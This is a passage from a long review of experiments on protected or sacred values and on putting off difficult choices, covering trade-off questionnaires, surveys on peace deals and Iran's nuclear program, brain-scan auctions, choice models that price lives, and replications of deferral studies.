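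Someone who values species above any amount of money can trade one species for another without contradiction. Such exceptions suggest that the person does not hold a strict rule against ever causing an extinction, but they do not show that the person would let a species go extinct for money. Baron and Leshner acknowledge that the vaccine question and others like it may also have prompted people to think of these trades.

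### Conflicts, small risks and small harms

If two values are both absolute, a person who can honor only one of them should be unable to choose. In the fifth experiment, 52 people imagined being president of the United States and judged cuts to ten programs, including famine relief in Africa, enforcement of civil rights laws and the care of paintings in the National Gallery. They then considered pairs of cuts. Baron and Leshner could compare protected with unprotected pairs for 32 of the participants.

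These participants gave one program priority in 53 percent of protected pairs and 57 percent of unprotected ones. They preferred to cut something from both programs in 35 and 45 percent, respectively. They were more likely to say that cutting one protected program to spare another would be morally wrong (34 percent, against 15 percent for unprotected pairs), but they rarely said that it would be wrong whichever program was cut (7 percent). They also said more often that choices between protected programs can always be avoided (23 against 12 percent), which looks like the wishful thinking that Baron and Spranca had predicted. But people mostly found a way to choose or compromise, which is poor evidence for incomparability. The experiment defined protected values loosely enough to include those of people who opposed a cut only because it might lead to worse ones, so some of these values may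 never have been absolute.

The sixth experiment used scenarios with a lower chance of harm. Participants acted as regulators deciding whether to approve genetically engineered wheat. In some cases the wheat might cause a fatal allergic reaction in one in a million people who ate it, and in others it might wipe out wild species. The benefits ranged from higher profits for American farmers to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. The researchers counted a value as protected when a participant said the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or unacceptable even then. The table shows how often participants approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

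| Chance of harm | Approval without a protected value | Approval with a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

If the loss of a species were infinitely bad, a one-in-10-million chance of losing it would be infinitely bad too, because any fraction of infinity is still infinite. A government that adopts 100 policies, each with a 10 percent risk of losing a different species, should expect to lose about ten species. People who accept small risks but call the loss of a species unacceptable whatever the benefit are therefore inconsistent, unless they treat very small chances as zero.

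Baron and Leshner ran the seventh experiment partly to check this possibility. Fifty-two people considered ten kinds of harm, such as a dolphin dying painfully in a net, with the probability varied and the number of occurrences set at 1, 5, 25 or 125. This time, people counted as having a protected value if they said that a program should go ahead only if there was no chance of any harm, or that it should not go ahead because nobody could be certain of that. Even so, people with protected values accepted a one-in-10-million chance of a single occurrence more than half the time. They also became less willing to accept the risk as the number of occurrences rose, and the number affected their answers about as much as it affected other people's, which is direct evidence against quantity insensitivity.

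The order of the questions also mattered. On protected issues, people accepted harm 36 percent of the time if they rated the specific risks first, but 18 percent if they first said which values were absolute. Perhaps people who had just declared a value absolute tried to answer consistently with it.

### Asking for a threshold or offering a list

The seventh experiment laid out its harms in a table of 16 rows, a format that may suggest to people that the researchers expect them to draw a line somewhere. Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, tested whether the format matters. They gave 74 students three of Ritov and Baron's scenarios. In one, opening a dam would save 20 species of fish upstream but wipe out some species downstream. Half of the students named their own threshold, as in the vaccine question. The other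 half saw a list and said whether they would open the dam if it wiped out 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 species. The table gives each group's average score, from Bartels's thesis. A higher score means accepting more harm from acting in order to prevent a greater harm.

| Scenario | Threshold, no protected value | Threshold, protected value | List, no protected value | List, protected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
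| Sending food to the larger of two refugee camps | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Trading a small forest for a large one | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Opening the dam | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

Students who considered the extinction of fish unacceptable no matter how great the benefit would sacrifice about 7 species to save 20 when they had to name a number, but about 13 when they worked through a list. They accepted less harm than other students when naming a number, but more when working through the list. The forest scenario shows the same reversal. In the refugee scenario, the differences could have been due to chance, partly because 78 percent of the students had a protected value, which left few others for comparison.

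Bartels and Medin think that asking for a threshold makes people consider whether they should do any harm at all, while a list implies that some trade-off is reasonable and leaves them to work out the best one. They credit the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with an analogy. A woman may be unwilling to sell an heirloom at any price, but if she decides to sell, her respect for it may lead her to insist on the best price.

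Baron objected that the highest and lowest scores on the list may not reflect sensitivity to quantity. A student who says yes to every line scores 0.9, which counts as very sensitive, but she may believe that one must always act to save the fish. This is a good reason to doubt the measure, but it does not support the idea of a fixed ban on harm, because a student with such a ban would say no to every line. Bartels (2008) also found that judgments depended on the format of the question. When people judged a harmful decision alone, their moral rules affected how much they approved of it. When they saw it beside the alternative, their judgments depended on total harm and not on whether the harm was caused or allowed.

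Tanner and Medin also challenged the link between protected values and omission bias. Their 78 students chose between acting and doing nothing in four environmental scenarios. In one, vaccinating would save 240 of 720 children for certain, while not vaccinating gave a one-in-three chance of saving them all. In other versions, acting was the gamble, or the same results were described as damage to health instead of children saved. Students with many protected values chose to act 66 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for those with few. The wording also had little effect on students with many protected values. When acting had a certain result, they chose it 80 percent of the time under the positive wording and 69 percent under the negative one, compared with 69 and 31 percent for students with few.

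Tanner and Medin measured something different from Baron and his colleagues. They counted a value as protected if a student said that people should take the action "no matter how small the benefits". This describes a duty to act, and people who believe in a duty to vaccinate will naturally prefer to vaccinate. The students also answered this question after making their choices, so some may have called an action a duty because they had just chosen it. Each version of the experiment had only about five students with few protected values. Baron and Ritov (2009), in *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments*, later found the link between protected values and omission bias again. The two sets of results are compatible if absolute rules can require actions as well as forbid them, and if the wording of the question determines which kind of rule a study measures.

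### When every option does harm

A rule against doing harm can't guide a choice in which every option does harm. *Moral choice when harming is unavoidable* (Berman and Kupor, 2020) reports six experiments on such choices, with 2,152 participants. In one experiment, some participants chose between a proposal that would feed 100 families without destroying any rain forest and one that would feed 500 but destroy an acre. Forty-six percent chose to destroy the acre. Other participants chose between feeding 100 families by destroying one acre and feeding 500 by destroying two. Seventy-eight percent chose to destroy two acres, although the extra acre fed the same 400 additional families.

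People were more willing to increase a harm they could not avoid than to cause one they could, even when the extra harm did less good. In a version of the runaway trolley problem, 26 percent of participants would push one person onto the tracks to save three. When they had to push someone either way, 39 percent chose to push two people and save five over pushing one and saving three. The second death saves only two more people, fewer than the three that most participants would not kill one person to save. The pattern also held with real donations, which the researchers made on behalf of raffle winners. When people could avoid giving anything to the opposing political party, 35 percent let it have a dollar so that their own side would get two more. When the opposing party was going to get at least two dollars anyway, 68 percent let it have another dollar for the same gain.

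In another experiment, researchers first asked 396 people whether cutting down tropical rain forest was acceptable. Three-quarters said it was not, however great the benefits. They then chose between building one water-treatment plant and building five but losing an extra acre of forest.

| | Could avoid destroying any forest | Had to destroy at least one acre |
|---|---|---|
| Protected value | 42% chose five plants | 67% chose five plants |
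| No protected value | 68% chose five plants | 74% chose five plants |

Two-thirds of the people with a protected value chose to destroy two acres of rain forest rather than one, in return for more plants. If they had given the forest absolute priority, they would have destroyed only one acre, however many plants the second brought. A rule such as "do not destroy rain forest" explains their choice better, because once they have to break it, it no longer gives them a reason to choose the smaller harm. Berman and Kupor suggest that people then want the violation to be worthwhile. Participants in a related experiment said this had influenced them, but only after they had chosen, so they may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons.

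The experiments gave people no way to reject both options. In one case, participants playing a doctor had to choose between ending life support for one dying child, which would save $800 for cancer research, and ending it for two, which would save $50,000 for the research. Seventy percent chose to end it for two. Some of them may have considered both options forbidden and picked one only because they had to, so their answers don't show that the trade had become acceptable to them.

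### Mistake, loose wording or pressure

Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held", and often careless generalizations. The best evidence for this is that people contradicted themselves. Participants who had insisted on no chance of any harm also accepted a small chance of it. In Berman and Kupor's experiment, 42 percent of those who had just said that no benefit could justify cutting down rain forest chose to cut some down to get four more water-treatment plants, even though they could have spared all of it.

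Some of these people may have had a real commitment but described it badly. Hardly anyone who says "never risk a life" means to rule out driving to the shops. On this reading, a person who admits an exception for a cure for malaria has corrected her wording, and can still refuse any offer a logging company is likely to make. Most of the exceptions people thought of traded like for like, which fits this reading. Bartels makes a related complaint that calling these answers errors does not explain when people will hold to a value and when they will give it up.

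Pressure on participants could also explain some of the changes. In the first experiment the interviewer told students that some of their answers might not really be protected values, which is a strong hint. Twenty-five of them knew her personally, though their results were no different from those of other students at the same university. The later experiments had no interviewer, but the written instructions still suggested that people could find exceptions if they tried. All the challenges encouraged people to allow exceptions. A fairer test would also ask people who already allow exceptions to think of reasons for never allowing them. If just as many changed their answers, the changes would mainly show that people are open to suggestion. Asking everyone again a month later, when the hint had faded, would also help.

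If a person accepts a counterexample to her claim that a value is absolute, and still accepts it after thinking it over, the claim was false as a description of her values. She may still have been right to refuse the trade actually on offer, and she may have been able to compare the options. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* describes people with protected values as unwilling to make trade-offs rather than unable. It also cites earlier research in which people found health risks such as cancer and osteoporosis hard to compare, yet often made consistent judgments about them.

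### One infinite answer in an average

How seriously to take an absolute answer matters in practice to governments that use surveys to decide what to protect. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 residents how much compensation they would need to accept the loss of a local forest. If 999 say $50 and one says no amount would be enough, the average is infinite, and that one resident has decided the matter for everyone. If another resident says the same about losing a clinic that the town could pay for by selling the timber, both averages are infinite and the town cannot use them to choose between the forest and the clinic.

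If the researcher left out the infinite answers, the people who care most about the forest would have no influence. The median, or middle answer, would stay at $50 even if 499 residents refused to name a price. Treating refusals as infinite values is also a problem. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite utility is a coherent idea. Twice infinity is still infinity, so a resident who valued one forest infinitely would gain nothing from saving a second.

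Baron and Leshner propose asking about small harms or small risks, where people are more willing to bargain, and scaling up the answers. If a resident would accept a one-in-100,000 chance of losing the forest in return for $10, the calculation would value the forest at $1 million. They leave open whether people would accept this calculation as a fair account of their values. A resident with a rule against destroying forests could reasonably reject it, because she never thought of taking a tiny risk as destroying a forest.

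## Sacred values in political conflicts, brain scans and policy surveys

In the questionnaire experiments, students and online volunteers gave up some of their absolute values when researchers challenged them, but few of them had much personal stake in a forest or a dolphin. Other researchers have asked people about land they live on, paid people to disavow their beliefs in writing, or used people's choices between government policies to estimate how much money they would accept for a death. The results seem to conflict, because some people become angrier when money is added to a deal that violates a sacred value, while others behave as if human lives have a price.

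### Peace deals with money attached

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller Islamist ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All participants opposed compromise on the issues in dispute, but only some, whom the researchers called moral absolutists, rejected it however great the benefit to their people. Among the settlers, 46 percent were absolutists about giving up part of the Land of Israel. Some 80 percent of the refugees were absolutists about the right of refugees to return to their former homes, and 54 percent of the students were absolutists about both that right and Jerusalem.

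The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The basic version required a painful concession. The second added a material benefit, and the third instead had the other side give up something it held sacred. The table shows one of the two sets of deals that each group received. All the deals would create two states.

| Group | Basic deal | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
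|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99 percent of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to the right of return |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up its sacred claim to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred claim to the West Bank |

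The team tried to give the symbolic concessions no practical value. For example, under the settlers' basic deal Israel would already take in no refugees, so a Palestinian promise to drop the right of return would change nothing in practice.

The added benefit reduced anger and support for violence among people who were not absolutists, as most negotiators would expect, but it increased both among absolutists. This backfire effect also appeared when the added benefit was a prosperous life free of war and terrorism rather than a payment.

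The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that a refugee would report joy at the news of a suicide attack. Among settlers, they cut the odds of intense support for violence by three-quarters. Participants did not think these deals were any more likely to bring peace, so the concessions must have worked in some other way.

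The backfire effect fits better with a rule against selling the land than with a ranking of outcomes, since a payment turns a concession into a sale. It would also fit a wish to show others that one cannot be bought. The effect is hard to explain as a ranking, even one that puts land above any amount of money, because both deals give up the same land and a settler with that ranking should still prefer the paid one. Incomparability doesn't explain the anger either, because someone who cannot compare land with money can still see that adding a billion dollars a year doesn't make the same loss worse.

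However, each person reacted to only one version of a deal and never had to choose between a paid and an unpaid one, so a settler who was furious about the payment might still have accepted it if the land was going to be given up anyway. Some of the refusals may also have been bargaining positions. Ginges and colleagues quote a Hamas spokesman who said in a 2006 interview that Israel should first apologize for the events of 1948, and then the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return.

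### Money and threats over Iran's nuclear program

A large offer might also make people suspect a trick. In *Emerging sacred values*, Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009) tested this by asking 75 Iranians to judge a deal in which Iran would give up its nuclear program and the United States would drastically cut its military aid to Israel. For half of them, the deal also included $40 billion from the European Union. Participants who thought Iran should keep the program no matter how great the benefits of stopping it expected the money to make Iranians angrier. This remained true after the researchers controlled for how misleading participants found the deal, but only eight participants were this opposed to giving up the program.

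In *Sacred values and conflict over Iran’s nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) ran a larger test with 1,418 Iranians, a little over half of them living in Iran. In the basic deal, Iran and Israel both gave up their nuclear energy programs and surrendered their facilities to the United Nations. One version added $40 billion for Iran, and another threatened more sanctions if Iran refused. Fourteen percent of participants treated the program as a sacred value. These participants approved of the deal less, and expected more public anger, when it came with money or a threat. The researchers combined these two versions because reactions to them did not differ significantly, so the published results don't show that money alone backfired. The drop in approval was also barely statistically significant.

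Disgust at a sale cannot be the whole explanation, because a threat of sanctions is not an offer to buy anything. Perhaps people resent any foreign pressure on something they connect with national independence. The Iranian government had compared the nuclear dispute to the country's struggle to nationalize its oil half a century earlier. Participants were also more likely to connect respect for Iran, national value and religious duty with nuclear energy than with nuclear weapons.

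In a separate survey of 579 Iranians about nuclear weapons, 13 percent treated the program as sacred, but neither money nor threats backfired among them. That group was only 75 people, and the difference between the two surveys was not statistically significant, so the weapons survey may have been too small to detect the effect.

### Paying people to sign away their beliefs

None of these participants stood to receive any money. Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, offered real payments to 43 adults, 32 of whom first read statements in a brain scanner. The statements formed 62 opposing pairs, such as preferring Coke or Pepsi, believing or not believing in God, and being willing or unwilling to kill an innocent person. Participants chose the statement in each pair that was true of them. They could later sell their choices by signing a document that said the opposite.

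For each choice, a participant either refused to sell or named a price between $1 and $100. A roll of two ten-sided dice then set an offer, and she sold if the offer was higher than her price. This gives people a reason to name the lowest price they would accept, because someone who would settle for $20 but asks for $60 will miss an offer of $40.

On average, participants put 59 percent of their choices up for sale. Most of the time they either asked for $1 or refused to sell, and they were least willing to sell statements about the sanctity of life, especially children's lives. Berns and his co-authors took a refusal as the sign of a sacred value, but refusing cost participants little. Each person was paid the average across all the items, including those not sold, so selling one more item for $50 would have added only about 80 cents. The researchers argue from the pattern of prices that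 a limit above $100 would have made little difference. Even so, these data can't distinguish a person who would sign for $10,000 from one who would never sign.

People sold more often for real money than they had said they would in an earlier round of hypothetical offers, but the hypothetical offers required more of them. For instance, people had to say whether they would accept money to disavow their belief in God for the rest of their lives, whereas the auction required only a signature.

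The scans recorded brain activity while people read the statements, before they knew about the auction. The researchers reasoned that if people treat a sacred value as a very large benefit, reading about it should activate brain areas that earlier studies had linked to calculating value. If they treat it as a rule, reading about it should activate areas linked to judging right and wrong and to recalling rules. Statements that people later refused to sell produced more activity in two areas of the second kind, the left temporoparietal junction and the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex. Statements they put up for sale produced more activity in parts of the parietal cortex, which the team linked to weighing costs and benefits. The prefrontal result held when the researchers set aside statements about illegal acts, so participants were not just recalling the law.

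These results are suggestive, but activity in a brain area doesn't reveal exactly what a person is thinking. The temporoparietal junction is also active when people work out what others believe, and the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex has a long-known role in language. Two areas often linked to value, the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, did not respond significantly more even to the statements people were willing to sell, so their lack of a stronger response to sacred values proves little. To identify the areas this group used for moral and for cost-benefit reasoning, the team also relied on reasons that participants gave 6 to 14 months later, so the scan results are not fully independent of self-reports.

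"Lives before money" ranks every outcome, but it is also a rule that someone could recall. The scans therefore cannot show whether a person is recalling this priority or a rule such as "never sell a life".

*Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* describes a later scanning study in which supporters of an Al Qaeda associate rated how willing they were to fight and die for different values. They answered faster for sacred values (4.7 seconds versus 5.5), which fits the finding that taboo choices are easy. But sacred values produced less activity in several areas, including the inferior frontal gyrus, which overlaps with the prefrontal area that was more active in the study by Berns and colleagues. Participants in that earlier study were reading rather than rating, but the contrast is still a reason to be cautious about treating activity there as a sign that someone is applying a rule.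 *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, adds that researchers chose people with extreme views for this kind of study, so the results may not apply to anyone else.

### How a choice experiment finds a price

Researchers can also estimate the price that people put on a life without asking them to name one. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between options that differ in several ways, and researchers calculate how much weight each difference must carry in an option's overall score to best predict the choices. *Diabolical dilemmas of COVID-19* (Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter, 2020) asked roughly 1,000 Dutch adults to choose between ways out of the lockdown that differed in deaths, injuries, lost schooling, lost income, taxes and pressure on health workers. An extra 10,000 deaths lowered an option's score by 0.572, and an extra €1,000 of tax per household lowered it by 0.196. People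 therefore treated 10,000 deaths as about as bad as a tax of €2,900 per household. Across the country's eight million households, that is roughly €2.3 million for each death.

This method assumes that a gain of one kind can always make up for a loss of another. Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018), in *Taboo trade-off aversion*, kept the assumption but added a penalty for taboo trade-offs:

*score = sum of (weight × change) for every effect + penalty × taboo*

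Here "taboo" is 1 if an option makes something sacred worse and something ordinary better, and 0 otherwise. The penalty should be negative. Paying higher taxes to save lives carries no penalty, because only the reverse exchange is taboo.

The researchers asked 99 Dutch car commuters to support or oppose 16 transport plans. Each plan raised or lowered car tax by €300 a year, travel time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by 5 a year. Suppose that a plan cuts tax and travel time but causes more injuries and deaths. Before the penalty, its score relative to leaving things as they are is

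1.05 + 0.57 − 1.01 − 0.69 − 0.63 = −0.71

The first four numbers are the effects on tax, time, injuries and deaths, and the last is a general preference for the current situation. The formula 1/(1 + e^−s) converts a score *s* into a share of supporters, which here is 33 percent. The penalty of −0.44 lowers the score to −1.15 and the expected support to 24 percent. In fact, 29 percent of the commuters supported this plan, although other people would die in exchange for the commuters' lower taxes and shorter trips.

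A finite penalty like this one means that people dislike a trade but will still make it if they gain enough. The evidence for the penalty was weak, since it was statistically significant only because the researchers had ruled out a positive value in advance. When the commuters rated how difficult each choice was, they found choices with more trade-offs harder, but here too a taboo trade-off did not add to the difficulty.

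### What Dutch patients' lives cost

*Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors* (Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2025) reports stronger evidence from a survey of 708 Dutch adults about health insurance. The policies differed in how many patients would die because insurance did not cover their treatment, and in the monthly premium everyone would pay. The table compares results from the ordinary formula with those from the formula that includes penalties.

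| What people would pay per month | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| To save 1,000 lives | €1.98 | €0.57 |
| To avoid a policy with more deaths and lower premiums | – | €20.26 |
| To avoid a policy with more deaths and a smaller rise in premiums than the alternative | – | €9.23 |

If the formula with penalties is right, the ordinary formula wrongly counts people's dislike of the trade as concern about each additional death, which makes the value they place on lives look about three and a half times as high as it is.

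In this model the penalty is the same whether a policy causes 1,000 deaths or 10,000. This is how people would behave if they had a rule against trading lives for money but would break it for a large enough benefit. However, the researchers built the fixed penalty into the formula rather than finding it in the answers. The penalty also applies only to policies that increase deaths, so it may partly reflect a general reluctance to make things worse. The researchers also set the penalty to zero for groups of respondents that seemed to like taboo trade-offs, a choice that favors their hypothesis. They considered such answers more likely to be noise or inattention.

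The 31 percent of people who cared most about deaths would pay €38 a month to avoid a policy that cut premiums but increased deaths, while the 17 percent who cared most about premiums would pay €7. The first group was less religious than the largest group and cared more about protecting vulnerable people, so aversion to these trade-offs does not depend on religious belief.

In a second survey, the same team asked 691 people about raising premiums to make lower-quality donor organs fit for transplant, and found no penalty on average. In the lockdown survey, by contrast, Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter found that policies combining more deaths with lower taxes drew a large penalty from 21 percent of respondents and a moderate one from another 54 percent.

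Only one group in the organ survey, about 16 percent of respondents, showed any sign of a penalty. Their choices depended on the number of deaths, with no clear effect of premiums or patients' quality of life. They may have given lives absolute priority over money, at least over the €5 to €20 a month at issue. If so, a finite price misdescribes them. A choice model of this kind always produces a finite price, even when the sample includes people who would never trade, because it averages their answers with everyone else's. Smeele and colleagues acknowledge that such prices make little sense for people who reject the trade.

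In *Do we say what we do?*, Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026) analyzed 651 of the same respondents again. Before choosing, about two-thirds of them had read a message explaining that people often answer hypothetical questions differently from real ones and urging them to choose as they would in real life. Those who had not read it would pay an average of one cent a month to avoid a taboo trade-off. Among them, religious people would pay €6.69 more than non-religious people, but this difference disappeared among those who had read the message. The message also lowered what people would pay to save lives by about a quarter to a third.

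If a reminder about real life was enough to remove the difference, some of the religious respondents' aversion was probably less firm than it first seemed. The researchers are more cautious and point out that people may state a lower price without changing their convictions.

### When money offends and when it persuades

Backfire effects can occur even when people have a finite price, because they may react badly to an offer that is too small. In the health insurance model, cutting the premium by €5 raises a policy's score by 0.23. But if the policy also leads to more deaths, the cut turns it into a taboo trade-off and triggers a penalty of 0.95, so support should fall. The cut would have to exceed €20 before the policy became more popular than with no cut.

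The peace deals may have worked the same way. Ginges and colleagues thought stronger incentives would cause more outrage, but they attached only one fixed benefit to each deal, so they could not test whether a larger benefit would have persuaded absolutists.

The difference probably also comes partly from the form of the question, since settlers and refugees could report anger while the Dutch respondents could only choose a policy. An average can also hide a backfire effect. Across all the Iranians who judged the nuclear energy deal, money and threats did not significantly change approval, because only a small minority treated the program as sacred.

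The populations differ too. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod contrast random surveys of people caught up in a conflict with the usual reliance on American student volunteers. But living in a conflict cannot be enough to make money backfire, since settlers and Palestinian students who were not absolutists reacted to it more favorably. Money can also backfire outside a conflict. Chorus and colleagues describe research in which people reacted very badly to an offer of money for accepting a hazardous facility in their neighborhood, but were much more willing to accept the facility when they heard that the community could spend the money on safer roads. Much like the symbolic concessions in the peace deals, the new description set one important value against another. People's beliefs about the value and the way the offer is presented therefore seem to matter more than where people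 live. The commuter survey can't be used to test this for the Dutch, because the researchers did not ask who regarded human life as sacred.

The effect of the stakes is harder to judge. The peace deals and the policy surveys were all hypothetical, so real money cannot explain why their results differ. But a settler was imagining possibly losing her home, while a Dutch respondent was thinking about a modest change in a monthly bill. The auction used real money, but offered at most $100 for a non-binding signature. Researchers cannot offer anyone a real peace deal, so for the largest stakes they have to rely on what people say they would do.

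## Experiments on putting off a difficult choice

Most of the people who condemned a peace deal or turned down a cheaper insurance policy knew what they wanted to reject. The engineer with two job offers would be happy with either job, but still asks both companies for another week. Psychologists call this choice deferral, a term that covers postponing a choice, looking for other options and not choosing at all. They have studied it mostly with shopping decisions, where nothing sacred is at stake, so sacred values can't explain the delay.

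### The second CD player

In *Choice under Conflict*, Tversky and Shafir (1992) asked people to imagine passing a store during a one-day clearance sale. Some read that the store had a popular Sony CD player for $99, well below the list price. Others read that it also had a top-of-the-line Aiwa for $169, another bargain. A third group could buy the Sony at its sale price or an inferior Aiwa at its regular price of $105.

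| On offer | Buy the Sony | Buy the Aiwa | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony only | 66% | – | 34% |
| Sony and a better, more expensive Aiwa | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| Sony and an inferior Aiwa | 73% | 3% | 24% |

The share of people who wait should not rise from 34 to 46 percent if people have a fixed ranking and pick the highest option available. A shopper who would buy the Sony when it is the only player on offer ranks it above waiting. When the better Aiwa is added, she buys whichever player she prefers and has no reason to start waiting. A second bargain can therefore reduce the share of people who wait but not increase it. Indifference doesn't explain the result, because a shopper who likes the two players equally still prefers both to waiting.

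Tversky and Shafir also ran a version with real rewards. People who had earned $1.50 for filling in a questionnaire could exchange the money for a metal pen worth a little over $2, and 25 percent kept the money. When the offer was either the metal pen or a pair of plastic ones, 53 percent kept the money.

Tversky and Shafir thought that conflict between the options made people put off choosing. The Sony is cheaper and the Aiwa is better, so the shopper has no decisive reason to buy either. But a second bargain could also make her think that prices are falling everywhere, which would give her a good reason to wait even if her ranking stayed the same. That explanation works less well for the pens, since nobody had promised a better offer later. People may also have kept the money because they feared regretting their choice of pen, or because comparing pens was too much trouble for such a small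 reward.

### Close calls and unsure preferences

In *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, Dhar (1997) tested whether people wait because they infer from the options in front of them that better ones exist. In one of his seven experiments, 300 students first looked at five products on sale at a chain of stores. They were then told that the first branch they visited had only one or two of the five, and that they could buy there or go on to another branch. Because they had already seen the full range, they learned nothing new about it from a second product at the first branch. The table shows the share who put off buying, averaged across four kinds of product, alongside results from an earlier experiment in which 190 students had no preview.

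| On offer | Put off buying, no preview | Put off buying, after preview |
|---|---|---|
| One attractive product | 41% | 36% |
| Two equally attractive products, similar to each other | 53% | 47% |
| Two equally attractive products, less similar | 51% | 48% |
| One attractive product and one inferior one | 28% | 18% |

The preview made little difference to the pattern, which counts against the idea that people wait because they have learned something about the market. Having more to read and compare doesn't explain the pattern either, since adding an inferior product also gave people more to read but made them more willing to buy.

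Dhar disagreed with Tversky and Shafir about why people put off choices. If people wait to avoid difficult trade-offs, they should wait more when two products differ in more ways, or by larger amounts, but they did not. He argued that people are unsure of their preferences and hesitate when neither product seems clearly better, because a slight preference might change on second thought. When 30 students thought aloud as they chose, those who put off a choice between two attractive products made about as many favorable comments on one (an average of 2.6) as on the other (2.4). Those who bought a product made 2.6 favorable comments on it and 1.4 on the other. The students who waited also said more in total, so they had not simply given up early to save effort.

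In his other experiments, Dhar kept the two options the same and changed what people did with them:

- Asking people to rate how every feature affected their choice made the options seem closer in value, and 17 percentage points more people put off choosing.
- Letting people take both options reduced deferral by 21 points. Many of those who waited must therefore have liked both options, rather than hoping for something better.
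- Asking people beforehand how many dollars they would pay for each extra feature reduced deferral by 15 points. The same exercise made almost no difference when one product was clearly better.

The dollar exercise is the most relevant to incomparability. If two answering machines have no ranking, putting prices on their features should not reveal one, so the drop in deferrals suggests that many people had a preference but needed help finding it. But the exercise may also have created a preference by making people use a common unit they would not have chosen. Dhar accepted that his products were easy to compare, and noted that choosing between two schools is not like choosing between graduate school and a job.

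Uncertainty can produce delay even in someone who values every option precisely. *The dynamics of deferred decision* (Bhatia and Mullett, 2016) models a person who gathers impressions for and against each option until one is far enough ahead, and who defers if time runs out first. When two options are close in value, the lead grows slowly, so time runs out more often. The model can therefore explain why close calls cause delay without assuming gaps in the person's ranking.

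In five studies reported in *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, Dhar and Nowlis found that hurrying people made them less likely to put off a choice between strongly competing options, but not when conflict was low. They explain that people in a hurry stop weighing everything and use a simpler rule, such as picking the option that is best on one important feature. This result is some evidence against incomparability as the reason for delay, since less time shouldn't make two options easier to rank, though a rushed person may also just pick one without ranking them.

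### Painful trade-offs

A car buyer may have to decide how much of their family's safety to give up for a lower price. In *Choosing to avoid*, Luce (1998) proposed that people put off decisions like this partly to avoid thinking about what could go wrong. In two experiments, she made decisions more or less distressing by changing the features at stake, and let people take an avoidant option such as keeping what they already had. People chose the avoidant option more often when the decision was more distressing, and those who chose it reported less negative emotion afterward.

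Luce also found that people who took the avoidant option tended to have spent longer on the decision, which is hard to explain as an attempt to save effort and fits what Dhar's students said aloud. Regret and fear of blame could still explain the avoidance, because a parent who buys the less safe car may dread both her own feelings after an accident and what her relatives would think. Incomparability is also possible, but these results don't require it, since the parent may know that she would pay $2,000 for better brakes and still hate having to think about it.

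People can also cope with a painful trade-off by refusing to give up the more emotional value. In three experiments, Luce, Payne and Bettman (1999), in *Emotional Trade-Off Difficulty and Choice*, found that people more often chose the highest quality, whatever the price, when they found that kind of quality more emotional or would have to accept a loss of it. This held even after the researchers accounted for how important people said quality and price were. A person who resists trading safety for money may therefore be avoiding a painful feeling as well as expressing how much she values safety. She can appear to give safety absolute priority, although the experiments showed only a stronger tendency to favor quality.

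*Attention, Attitudes and Action* (2016) reports that fear unrelated to the decision made people more likely to choose when they could defer. So if distress leads people to avoid a decision, its source seems to matter. The distress in Luce's experiments came from the options themselves, and people could escape it by not choosing.

### What happened in 40 replications

Researchers have no agreed measure of conflict. As Dhar points out, they usually assume that it depends on how much the options' advantages and disadvantages differ, and early studies measured it by how long people took to decide. Tversky and Shafir created conflict by choosing which products to show, Dhar counted favorable thoughts, and Luce asked people how they felt. These measures can give different results. For example, the taboo choices in the Zurich experiments were easy but unpleasant, so they would show more conflict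 on a measure of feelings than on a measure of difficulty.

*A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* (Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson, 2023) reexamined the published data and reported 40 replications with 26,703 people, about 20 times as many as in all of Dhar's experiments combined. The researchers tested whether people defer more when two options compete than when there is only one option or one is plainly better, and whether difficult emotional trade-offs cause more deferral than easy ones. They concluded that the results cast doubt on whether the earlier findings replicate, and that a reliable link between creating conflict and putting off a choice still needs to be shown.

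The replications greatly weaken the evidence that a second good offer makes people wait. The percentages in the CD player experiment would still contradict a fixed ranking if they held up, but we can't assume that they will in another sample. The replications don't rule out that people sometimes stall over close calls, since a choice between two imaginary products may not create conflict. They are also less relevant to Dhar's experiments in which the options stayed the same and only the task changed.

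A second option may also make people more likely to buy. In *Why are consumers less likely to buy a product* (2013), Daniel Mochon found that a shopper may buy a Sony DVD player when the store also has another model, but not when the Sony is the only one. A single option makes people want to see what else there is. If a second option satisfies that wish but also makes the choice harder, it could increase or reduce purchases, depending on the product and the shopper. That might be one reason the original results are hard to reproduce, though this is only a guess.

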